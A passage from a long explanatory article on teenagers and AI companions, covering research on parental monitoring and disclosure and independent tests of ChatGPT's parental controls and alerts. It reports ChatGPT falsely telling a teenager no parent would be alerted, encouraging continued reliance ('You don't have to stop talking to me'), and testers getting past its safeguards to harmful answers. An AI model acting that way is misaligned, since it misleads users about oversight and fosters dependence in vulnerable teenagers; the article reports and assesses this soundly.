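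Character.AI restricted use by under-18s while the study was running, and the researchers let the remaining families skip activities. Parents who want to repeat the exercise now would have to use a different service, with different characters and safeguards.

### Whether knowing it is a machine helps

A parent and child who watch a film together can argue about the same scene, but a companion's message may make sense only to someone who has read the previous three months of conversation. If a mother criticizes the companion at dinner, her teenager can tell it what she said and get a sympathetic reply about how unfair that was.

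Pointing out that the companion isn't a person may achieve little, since the Character.AI users described earlier knew this and were attached anyway. People also cry over characters in novels while knowing that they don't exist, and a companion, unlike a novel, answers its user by name.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some support for reminders that a chatbot has no feelings, since adolescents felt less close to the version that mentioned this. But that version also avoided the warm language and promises of the other, so the reminder may have contributed little to the difference.

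Research on advertising is mixed on the similar question of whether people resist persuasion better once they understand it. The 2007 experiment suggests that children do. But *Young Adolescents and Advertising on Social Network Games* (2016) reports that young adolescents who better understood the advertising's persuasive intent were more likely to intend to ask for the product. Perhaps those who most wanted the product paid the most attention. Adolescents whose parents talked with them supportively also tended to understand the advertising better, so parents may teach their children to recognize persuasion without helping them resist it.

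Lessons about AI could have the same problem. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, an older review, concluded from limited evidence that media literacy lessons alone did not work, although parental mediation probably helped. Lessons on AI may do better, particularly if students experiment with the software rather than listen to warnings about it. One boy in the Character.AI study said that understanding the technology made a companion seem "more like a mechanism than an organism". He predicted that people who understood it less would become attached more easily, but he was talking about others and had never depended on a companion himself.

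Learning about AI companions probably helps teenagers most by making them less likely to believe what a companion says. A teenager who has seen a character invent a stepson has a good reason to doubt its advice on dieting. This knowledge probably does less to weaken an attachment, because a teenager can know that a companion is an AI and still find comfort in its reply at two in the morning. Weakening the attachment probably means addressing the need behind it, as Radesky and colleagues recommend.

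### Two ways to have the conversation

The following conversations are invented illustrations. In both, a parent has noticed that a 15-year-old talks to a companion most nights.

In the version of the conversation that closes the subject, the parent begins with "You do know that thing isn't real?" The teenager says yes. The parent says it's sad to need a computer for a friend, asks to hear everything the teenager has told it, and warns that the app will be deleted if this continues. The teenager says it's only for writing stories and goes upstairs. A more honest answer, such as admitting to being lonely, would have given the parent another reason to delete the app.

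In the version that invites disclosure, the parent asks in the car what the companion is like to talk to. The teenager says it doesn't get bored of hearing about the same thing. The parent says that must be a relief and, after a while, asks what the thing is. The teenager says a group of friends has stopped inviting them out.

The parent asks about the friends first and doesn't bring up the companion for a few minutes. Later they ask whether it ever disagrees with the teenager. The teenager isn't sure, so the parent suggests telling it the same story from a friend's point of view to see whether it takes that side too. If it does, the teenager has seen that it may sympathize with whoever is telling the story, which a lecture might not have got across. The parent still sets a limit: phones will stay downstairs after eleven because the teenager is exhausted every morning. They then ask whether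 anything would make that difficult.

The second parent is just as strict about sleep but uses autonomy-supportive talk, which means asking before judging, giving a reason for the rule and leaving room for objections. This may take several attempts, and some teenagers will say "it's fine" whichever approach a parent takes.

Parents should be careful about promising never to take the companion away in return for honesty. If the companion is encouraging self-harm, they will have to break that promise when their child is at risk. A promise like "I won't be angry with you for telling me" is easier to keep.

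## What parents know, and how monitoring affects what adolescents tell them

Parents usually have to find out about a harmful companion relationship before they can do anything about it. In 2000, after studying 14-year-olds in Sweden, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr concluded that most of what parents know comes from what their children choose to tell them, which researchers call disclosure. Psychologists had long assumed that this knowledge came from monitoring. If parents also learn about AI companions mostly through disclosure, a parent who checks up on a teenager may learn little, and will learn even less if the teenager then stops talking.

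### How parents come to know things

In *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain the mistake behind the older view. Researchers defined monitoring as something parents do, such as keeping track of where their children are and who they are with, but most measured it by asking adolescents how much their parents "REALLY know" about these things. Adolescents whose parents knew more stole, fought and vandalised property less, so researchers concluded that monitoring kept them out of trouble, even though they had not established how the parents found out.

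Stattin and Kerr asked separately about parents' questions, parents' rules (such as needing permission to stay out late) and what adolescents told their parents. Parents' knowledge depended mostly on what adolescents told them, and adolescents who told more were less delinquent. One explanation is that adolescents with nothing to hide talk freely. Their parents then know a lot, and monitoring appears to work even if the parents never checked anything. Later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines also found that parents knew about things when adolescents told them. Some Chilean adolescents told their parents almost everything, although their parents did not actively monitor them.

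Other researchers think Stattin and Kerr underestimated parents' role. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item in Stattin and Kerr's disclosure questionnaire asked whether adolescents were willing to tell. Some adolescents talk only when a parent asks, so some apparent disclosure may be answers to parents' questions. An American study from 2010 found that mothers' questions were followed by less delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted their parents' right to set rules.

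Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, tested both views on 1,515 Swedish adolescents, surveyed three times as their average age rose from 13 to 15.7. They compared each family with its own usual level, as Geurts and colleagues did in the Dutch study of social media rules.

| Change from the family's usual level | What followed a year later | Standardised coefficients |
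|---|---|---|
| Adolescent tells parents more | Less delinquency | −0.18 and −0.16 |
| Parents set more rules | Slightly less delinquency | −0.06 and −0.06 |
| Parents ask more questions | No clear change in delinquency | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Parents ask more questions | Adolescent tells more | 0.17 and 0.16 |
| Adolescent becomes more delinquent | Adolescent tells less | −0.06 and −0.10 |

Asking questions did nothing directly, but it was followed by more disclosure, and disclosure was followed by less delinquency. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a rough size for this indirect route over two years:

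0.17 × −0.16 ≈ −0.03

That effect is tiny, and the adolescents reported everything themselves, including what their parents did. A smaller Dutch study that also compared each family with itself over time found no such effect of disclosure a year later. The last row of the table may matter most to parents, because it shows that adolescents told their parents less after getting into more trouble. A parent who relies on disclosure may therefore learn least when the adolescent is in the most trouble.

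These studies asked about nights out, which a parent can't look up afterwards. A companion's chat log may contain every word, so reading it can tell a parent things the adolescent wouldn't say if asked, at least until the adolescent starts deleting chats. But usually nobody else sees the chat, whereas a neighbour or another parent might mention a party. If anyone else knows about the chats, it is most likely a brother or sister, since older adolescents in one American study told their siblings about as much as they told their mothers.

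### How much parents know about chatbot use

In the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, which covered 1,458 parents and their teenagers, 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots and about three in ten were unsure. The gap between the 64% of teenagers who used them and the 51% of parents who said so means that a sizeable share of the users had a parent who didn't know, even if every parent who said yes was right:

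(64 − 51) ÷ 64 ≈ 20%

So at least one in five teenage users had a parent who was unaware, and the share is higher if some parents said their teenager was a user when the teenager said otherwise. Awareness of companions must be even lower, since a parent who knows only about homework help counts as aware in this survey.

Just over half of the parents had ever talked with their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten never had. Berkane and colleagues cite another survey in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the past six months. These figures can both be right because the first covers any conversation about chatbots, while the second covers only recent ones about appropriate use. In Pew's survey, 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 a year had raised the subject, compared with 56% of parents in the highest income group.

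Articles about teenagers and AI often mention that 63% of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody. UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, written by clinicians for parents, cites this figure. It comes from McBain and colleagues' survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, but applies only to the fifth or so who had sought such advice. That is roughly 190 people, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. Many of them were also adults, since the odds of having sought advice were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. When a 20-year-old doesn't tell their parents about using a chatbot, that hardly suggests the parents have failed.

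The figures on whom they told are more worrying for parents. AJMC reports that 28.0% told a friend and 16.4% told a trusted adult, a group that included teachers and doctors as well as parents. The article describes these as shares of those who told somebody, but that would mean most of them told neither a friend nor a trusted adult. The percentages are more likely shares of everyone who sought advice. If so, only about one in six told any trusted adult, and fewer told a parent.

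Young people who tell nobody that they ask chatbots for mental health advice may not be hiding it. Perhaps nobody asked, and plenty of people presumably read about depression online without telling anyone. McBain and colleagues see an advantage in the privacy, according to Psychiatric News' *One in five adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice*, because it may spare young people the stigma of telling an adult or a friend. But if the chatbot gives bad advice, nobody is there to correct it. Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, concludes in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that adults should start the conversation.

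### What parents can see from outside the chat

Surveys show that many parents are unaware of their children's chatbot use, but they don't show which parts of it parents miss. The Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied give some idea, because they come from both teenagers and parents. The researchers used search terms and a language model to find relevant posts among more than three million from January 2023 to July 2026. They kept 1,489 posts from two teenager forums and 139 from six parenting forums. A language model then labelled the uses, risks and benefits in each post, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on 100 posts.

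| Topic | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts | Signs outside the chat | Obvious in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% | Few | Yes |
| Attachment and dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% | Long hours, late nights | Less so |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% | None | No |

The last two columns summarise the researchers' explanation. Parents can notice what happens in a chat through signs outside it, such as a teenager still typing at two in the morning, or by reading the log, where sexual messages stand out. When a teenager tells a companion about a fight with a friend, there is no outside sign, and the conversation looks ordinary even to a parent who reads it. Parents therefore tend to miss emotional support, the use teenagers wrote about most.

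Parents and teenagers also described some of the same problems differently. Each group said in about 9% of its posts that AI was replacing human contact. Teenagers wrote about losing touch with friends and partners as well as parents, while parents mainly feared that their children would stop talking to them. That fear has some basis, since one teenager wrote that they told ChatGPT everything and their parents and friends nothing. The adolescents Stattin and Kerr studied had no confidant that was always available and never got annoyed. If adolescents tell companions what they used to tell their parents, parents lose part of their main source of knowledge.

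Loneliness came up often in teenagers' posts but hardly at all in parents' descriptions of their children. Some teenagers also complained that chatbots promoted ideal body shapes, a risk that no parent mentioned. A parent who asks a teenager what is wrong with these apps may therefore learn about risks they wouldn't find by reading the log.

#### Other explanations for the gap

The difference over sexual content is partly a difference of opinion. Both groups know about romantic and sexual use, which teenagers wrote about in 25% of their posts and parents in 36%, but parents are far more likely to call sexual content a risk (47% to 6%). What parents can see explains less of this gap than of the gap in emotional support.

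Parents tend to post after an alarming discovery, which would also increase the share of posts about sexual content and reduce the share about benefits, even if parents in general knew exactly what their children were doing. Parents mentioned entertainment as a benefit about as often as teenagers did (14% vs. 12%), which seems to count against this explanation, but most of the parents who mentioned it were describing young children.

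The study's biggest limitation is that the parents who posted are not the parents of the teenagers who posted, so it can't show that any particular parent was unaware of their teenager turning to a companion for emotional support. A study that asked parents and teenagers from the same families about the same companion would settle this.

The figures for emotional support are also the less reliable ones. Only seven parenting posts mentioned it as a benefit, and the language model's labels for it matched the researchers' only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 for sexual content. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 27%, and the explanation that parents can learn about this kind of use mainly from the adolescent fits what Stattin and Kerr found.

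### When monitoring feels like an intrusion

Monitoring can reduce what parents know if it makes adolescents more secretive. In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), Skyler Hawk's research group followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. Increased secrecy helped to explain the link for mothers, who noticed their children becoming more secretive and then reported knowing less. The study did not find this pattern for fathers.

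The cause could also run the other way. A parent who feels shut out may start to snoop, and an adolescent who is already keeping secrets may be quicker to feel spied on. *Mind your own business!!*, an earlier study by Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2009), raises a similar possibility about arguments, which may result from intrusion but may also make adolescents see their parents as intrusive. Probably both happen, and a family can get stuck in a cycle of snooping and hiding.

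Parents may not realise they are intruding. Hawk and colleagues suggest that parents often treat information about their child as belonging to them, or as shared. A mother who pays for her son's phone might feel as entitled to read his chat log as his school report, while he considers it as private as a diary. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe an experiment in which American adolescents read about invented parents who were moderately or highly controlling. The adolescents judged the parents most harshly for being highly controlling about personal matters, which would include a romance with an AI companion, and took such control as a sign that the child mattered less to them.

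Adolescents can't resent monitoring they don't know about, but secret monitoring usually stays secret only until the parent reads something alarming. The parent then has to do something about it, and it is hard to bring up a conversation without revealing that one has read it.

An invented example shows how reading the log could leave a parent knowing less. If what the adolescent says and what the log contains are independent, then:

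chance of finding out = 1 − (1 − chance the adolescent tells) × (1 − chance the log reveals it)

Suppose an adolescent would tell a parent about a serious problem 40% of the time, and the chat log would reveal it 50% of the time. A parent who reads the log finds out in 70% of cases (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). Then the adolescent discovers the reading, deletes most chats and talks less, so the chance of telling the parent falls to 25% and the chance that the log reveals the problem falls to 10%. The parent now finds out in only about 33% of cases (1 − 0.75 × 0.9), compared with 40% if they had never looked. Reading the log routinely can therefore leave a parent knowing less than not reading it, even if the first reading was informative.

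#### Monitoring apps

Many parents who want to monitor a phone install an app. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues examined 75 Android apps meant to keep teenagers safe online and identified 42 different features. About 89% of the features helped parents block or watch what teenagers did, and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour, according to Spokane Public Radio's *To keep teens safe online they need to learn to manage risk* (2017). Pamela Wisniewski, who led the study, called many of the apps "extremely privacy invasive" in IEEE Computer Society's *A New Approach to Internet Safety Apps Helps Teens Regulate Their Own Online Activity*.

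Counting the apps' features doesn't show how they affect families. In *A matter of control or safety*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 parents and their 13- to 17-year-olds and found that more parental control went with more online risk, and that teenagers who had already been victims online were more likely to have a parent who monitored them. Parents may therefore be using the apps in response to trouble, a possibility that also complicates surveys of parental rules. In Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues' *Safety vs. Surveillance*, many children who reviewed such apps complained about lost privacy and excessive restrictions, although some appreciated help with screen time or protection from harmful content. These reviews may overrepresent complaints, because children who are content with an app have less reason to review it.

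These apps date from before AI companions became popular. The stakes are probably higher now, because a parent who could once read what a teenager told friends by text could now read companion chats containing things the teenager wasn't willing to tell another person.

### Reading the log when an adolescent may be in danger

The best argument for reading a chat log is that it may contain the only sign of an emergency, and preventing a suicide attempt is worth a few months of resentment. In Berkane and colleagues' collection, one parent found encouragement towards suicide in their daughter's chat history. Another searched a child's phone after self-harm and discovered a companion app. Waiting for such an adolescent to bring it up could be fatal, and the Swedish study suggests that adolescents in trouble tell their parents less than usual.

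The log can also help a parent choose the right response, because an adolescent who has told a companion about a plan to die needs different help from one who has been writing a sad story. But reading it takes time, so a parent who fears for a child's life should first stay with the child and call a crisis line or emergency services, and look at the phone later.

One reason to give adolescents private space is that a parent checking a chat log for signs of self-harm could also find other sensitive material. One teenager in the Reddit posts, for example, began to question their sexual orientation after role-play with a female character. A parent could discover this before the teenager was ready to tell anyone, and some parents would react badly. Other adolescents use a companion to complain about their parents or to describe mistreatment at home. If a parent is mistreating the adolescent,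 letting that parent read the log could put the adolescent at greater risk.

Adolescents also need some practice running their own lives, and a 17-year-old needs more than a 13-year-old. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that Swedish adolescents whose parents monitored them restrictively came to feel overcontrolled. Those who felt this way later broke more rules and had more symptoms of depression and lower self-esteem. So a parent who reads the log every week to protect a teenager's mental health could harm it.

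Companion chats may not be private even when parents don't monitor them. The UMass Chan clinicians warn that companies may store conversations, use them to train models or let staff review them. Adolescents should know this, but it doesn't give parents the same access. A parent who reads the chats can ground a teenager or treat them differently at home, which a stranger at a company can't.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different situations. When a parent has a specific reason to fear serious harm, such as fresh injuries, a goodbye message or talk of wanting to die, the possible benefit of reading the conversations is large enough to justify risking the adolescent's trust. Without such a sign, even if the parent feels a general unease about AI, reading is unlikely to uncover an emergency and risks the same damage to trust. Companies that alert parents to dangerous conversations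 are trying to spare them this choice by letting them learn of the danger without reading everything else.

Parents can watch for some warning signs without reading the chats. The UMass Chan clinicians suggest looking for a teenager who spends more and more time with a companion, makes less effort with other people, becomes distressed when they can't use it, or turns to it instead of a person in a crisis. These signs come from clinical experience and are more useful for spotting dependence than for spotting suicidal thoughts. If a teenager shows several of them, parents should talk with the teenager before searching the chats.

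How parents read the chat log also affects how much of their child's trust they lose. When the app is first installed, they can tell a 13-year-old that they will read the chats only if they think someone is in serious danger, and that they will tell the child when they do. If they do read them, they can look for messages about the danger and skip those about a crush or complaints about the family. No study seems to have tested whether such an agreement preserves trust. But adolescents are more willing to tell their parents things when they accept that their parents have a right to know, and most would probably accept that right more readily for suicide than for a crush.

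How parents react to what they find may matter as much as whether they look. Angry reactions to bad news don't help, according to the Swedish research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review. A teenager whose father reads about self-harm in a chat log and shouts learns to use a different app next time, but if he sits down and asks how long it has been this bad, the teenager may tell him more than the log did.

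## Parental controls and alerts supplied by AI companies

OpenAI has sent parents alerts about dangerous ChatGPT conversations since September 2025, and lets them change settings on a teenager's account. Two outside groups tested the alerts in 2026 and found that some arrived within minutes, but many conversations about suicide or self-harm triggered none.

### How ChatGPT's controls work

The controls work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent sends an invitation by text or email and the teenager accepts it, or the teenager invites the parent. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. If the parents are separated, an alert might therefore go to the one who is far from the teenager.

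The parent can then change settings that the teenager can't override while the link lasts. These are the ones most relevant to companion use:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Limits graphic content, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play |
| Saved memories | On | Lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about the teenager |
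| Voice mode | On | Lets the teenager talk to ChatGPT aloud |
| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT on the linked account between two set times |
| Study Mode | Off | Starts new chats with tutoring instead of answers |

Among these controls, turning off ChatGPT's saved memories probably comes closest to limiting attachment. Character.AI users seemed to become attached partly because companions remembered details from earlier conversations, so ChatGPT might feel less like a friend if it didn't, though nobody seems to have tested this.

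Some of the settings are weaker than they look. Parents can set only one period of quiet hours, so they can't block both the school day and the night. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a long-running role-play could continue under the old settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found that a teenager could get round quiet hours by changing a setting on the device. Leaving Study Mode was even easier, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

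Alerts begin with software that looks for messages suggesting serious self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether the teenager shows signs of acute distress. If they think so, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, with links to sources of help. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's account over violence, and in August it added alerts about eating disorders.

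OpenAI expected some false alarms from the start. It said in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page of its launch announcement, that when it wasn't sure, alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It also said it was working out when to contact the emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

### What parents can't see or control

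Linking accounts doesn't let parents read conversations. Parents who get an alert learn that their child may have written about self-harm, for example, but not what the child wrote. This is a reasonable compromise, since parents who routinely read chat logs can end up knowing less if their teenager becomes more secretive.

OpenAI's parental controls don't tell parents about ordinary reliance on ChatGPT. None of the alerts concerns dependence, and OpenAI's list of parental settings doesn't include a report on hours of use. A teenager could confide in ChatGPT every night until quiet hours began and never trigger an alert.

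Parents also can't allow schoolwork while blocking emotional support, though many would like to. Study Mode changes how ChatGPT helps with homework, but it doesn't stop a teenager from starting a chat about a break-up.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does, so the parent can at least ask why. A parent can also make linking a condition of having a phone, so a teenager who accepts the invitation may not have done so freely.

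ChatGPT can give teenagers the wrong idea about alerts. In one test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, it told the user of a linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believed this would have good reason to feel tricked if their parents then received an alert.

### Unlinked accounts and adult accounts

A teenager who gives their real age but doesn't link their account to a parent's still gets OpenAI's teenage version, including the filter for sensitive content. But no parent receives alerts, and the teenager decides whether to set quiet hours.

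A teenager who registers as an adult also avoids the protections for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, for example, safe search in the company's web browser hides explicit links from teenagers by default, while some adults can turn it off.

OpenAI says it estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times they use ChatGPT, and moves accounts that seem to belong to under-18s to the teenage version. The Institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats. They wrote about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and sometimes said they were 13.

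ChatGPT sometimes repeated the correct age in its replies but never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version. A parent who saw such a reply could easily assume the protections were on. The age estimate may need more than a week to work, since one of its signals is how long the account has existed, but a week is a long time to leave a 13-year-old with the adult version.

Parents can keep their child from accidentally getting an adult account by setting up the account with them and checking the date of birth. That won't stop a teenager from opening another account later.

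### What other companies have offered

In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that told parents how long their teenager had spent on the app and which characters the teenager talked to most, without showing the chats. A parent could use this to spot possible dependence, such as four hours a day with one character, but it would reveal little about a suicidal conversation.

The email became less important once Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat that November. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the assets it put up for sale included users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Character.AI said in December that the buyer would not get under-18s' accounts or data. Teenagers and parents rarely think about who might own a chat log in two years.

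Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off private chats with its AI characters, block individual characters and see which topics their teenager discussed. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version, but kept its general assistant available to them. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

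A list of topics gives parents more information than an alert and less than a transcript. It could help parents find out whether their teenager confides in a chatbot, but the word "sexuality" on that list might reveal something the teenager wasn't ready to share.

Google lets parents turn off its Gemini chatbot on a child's account through Family Link, its system for supervising children's devices.

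### Tests of the alerts

Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that alerts from ChatGPT's parental controls often arrived more than 24 hours late. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, which used a simulated teenager's account, also found delays in enforcement, as well as problems with how ChatGPT established users' ages. Both tests came before OpenAI launched the teenage version in August 2026.

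The 2026 tests produced mixed results:

| Test | Linked accounts | What testers did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen, free | One conversation each, lasting up to an hour | None |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, before the August launch | One, paid | 990 messages over several weeks | Two, after three hours and three days |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, after the launch | One, paid | 450 messages over several weeks | Two, both within an hour |
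| Center for Countering Digital Harm, October | Four, free | 30 questions each, then follow-ups | Three, to two of the four parents |

#### New accounts and accounts with a history

For its test of new accounts, the Institute invented four teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Testers played each one for different lengths of time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes or an hour, to find out how much conversation would set off an alert. The testers were explicit about the danger from the first few messages, but no parent account received anything.

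The two accounts that produced alerts had been part of a much larger test, in which child psychiatrists decided beforehand which messages called for a crisis resource. In the later round, 251 of the 450 messages called for one. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user.

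Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether their child wrote the message ten minutes ago or the night before.

The most quoted result of this assessment is rather misleading. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes it sound as if the system failed 448 times. But 199 of those prompts didn't call for a crisis resource, and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts to know that something is wrong. The two alerts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, came from the same account and arrived within an hour, which is how the system should work. The dozen accounts that triggered no alerts are much stronger evidence against it.

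OpenAI told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because it has to verify that the adult is the teenager's parent, and that it had committed to sending alerts within an hour once that was done. When it reviewed the Institute's draft, it put the delay at about three hours. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the lack of alerts from them shows only that a family isn't protected in the first few hours. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

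The Institute receives some funding from makers of the products it evaluates. This could bias it in their favour, but such bias is hard to see in its report, where it advises teenagers not to use ChatGPT.

#### Four pairs of accounts

Brinsa reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm, called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until 2026, set up accounts for four imaginary 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. They linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day, which avoided the problem of the linking delay. From 13 to 16 October, they used each account to ask the same 30 questions, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and started a new conversation for each question.

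The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI later told the Irish parent in a second alert that it would pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received an alert about eating disorders or drugs.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the Center's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". That can be true only if each question counts as a separate case. Half of the parents received an alert, which is the more useful figure for a real family.

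However, four accounts are too few to estimate reliably how often alerts work. Alerts worked in two of the four, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the true rate.

#### Why some accounts produced alerts

The Center's results make the Institute's explanation less likely, at least in its strongest form. The British and Irish accounts were new and free and produced alerts within 15 minutes, so an account doesn't need weeks of history or a paid subscription to trigger one. Perhaps several worrying conversations in a row are enough, and the Institute's new accounts had only one each. But this doesn't explain why the American and Canadian accounts, which were used to ask the same questions, produced no alerts.

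Human reviewers may cause some of the inconsistency. Two reviewers may disagree about the same messages, and one who sees questions about suicide, drugs and extreme diets from the same account within three days may suspect a test. If reviewers dismiss conversations for that reason, alerts would work better for real teenagers than for test accounts. Only OpenAI can check this, because outsiders can't see which conversations the software flagged and which the reviewers dismissed. OpenAI could publish the number of each without revealing anything about individual teenagers.

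The Institute also found faster alerts in AI mental health apps designed for teenagers. When its testers disclosed the same kinds of danger to these apps, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes.

### Tests of ChatGPT's answers

Alerts matter partly because ChatGPT doesn't always answer safely. The Center's researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the others trying to get past the safeguards, which raised the total to 98 (82%). Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) explains that an answer counted as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour, even if it included a warning or a crisis line.

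OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers don't apply the same method consistently to other AI products. This objection matters for ranking companies, but not for a parent who wants to know whether ChatGPT is safe. A better objection is that the 82% measures what determined adults could get rather than what a typical teenager would see, although a teenager with an eating disorder can be very determined.

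The Institute ran the same mental health messages before and after OpenAI launched its teenage version. Among the 201 messages that warranted a crisis resource, the share of answers that included a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, and for depression from 63% to 3%. But the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teenage settings didn't necessarily cause these changes.

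It is good to advise teenagers to tell an adult, but they still decide whether to do it. The alert is meant to help when they don't.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch, although it sometimes answered as though it were the user's partner. For parents whose main worry is sexual role-play, the default filter on a teenage account probably protects their children better than anything they could set up themselves.

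ChatGPT did much worse when the concern was a teenager's attachment to it. When testers said that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. Reminders to take a break appeared twice in nearly 2,000 messages, each time in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 messages across several chats in three hours saw none.

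### Missed crises and false alarms

Any alert system misses some crises and flags some teenagers who are not in crisis, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. In a hypothetical example, a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1% of them are in crisis. The system catches 70% of the crises and wrongly flags 1% of the other teenagers.

- teenagers in crisis: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
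- correct alerts: 10,000 × 0.70 = 7,000
- missed crises: 10,000 − 7,000 = 3,000
- false alerts: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

The share of alerts that are correct is then:

7,000 ÷ (7,000 + 9,900) ≈ 41%

More than half of the parents who receive an alert have a teenager who isn't in crisis. The system correctly classifies 99% of such teenagers, but there are so many of them that the remaining 1% produce most of the alerts. In an app for teenagers with mental health problems, a larger share of users would be in crisis. If that share were 20% and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of alerts would be correct, so copying such an app is unlikely to make ChatGPT's alerts as accurate.

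Human review can remove many false alarms, but reviewers can also dismiss real crises. If they dismiss nine in ten of the false alerts and, by mistake, one in ten of the correct ones, 990 false alerts and 6,300 correct ones remain. About 86% of the remaining alerts are correct, and 8,910 families are spared a false alarm. However, the number of missed crises rises from 3,000 to 3,700, or roughly one more missed crisis for every 13 false alarms avoided.

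Most parents would probably accept 13 false alarms to avoid missing one suicidal crisis, which is an argument for sending alerts in doubtful cases. But if the 1% false-alarm rate applied each month and the errors were independent, about 11% of teenagers who were never in crisis would trigger at least one false alert within a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Parents who have received two false alerts may respond less urgently to the next alert, and a teenager whose short story triggered one may switch to an account that isn't linked to a parent's.

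The harm from a false alarm depends a lot on how the parent reacts. OpenAI could help by saying in the alert how often such alerts are mistaken.

### What should trigger an alert

Parents and experts would probably want different alerts, because in the research that Berkane and colleagues cite, parents judged risk by single messages and experts judged it by patterns. Alerts based on single messages would be more frequent and catch more emergencies, but would also report many harmless flirtations. Alerts based on patterns would be better at detecting dependence, but could come too late in a crisis.

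What should trigger an alert probably depends on the harm. One explicit statement about a plan to die should be enough, because waiting for a pattern could be fatal. Dependence rarely requires action within the hour, so a monthly summary of time spent and late-night use would suit it better. ChatGPT's alerts cover emergencies, but if the Institute is even partly right about account history, parents sometimes get an alert only after a pattern has emerged.

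Age should matter too, since a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a 13-year-old. But the Institute detected no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. Parents can adjust the settings, but OpenAI's help page describes no way to choose how serious a danger must be before they receive an alert.

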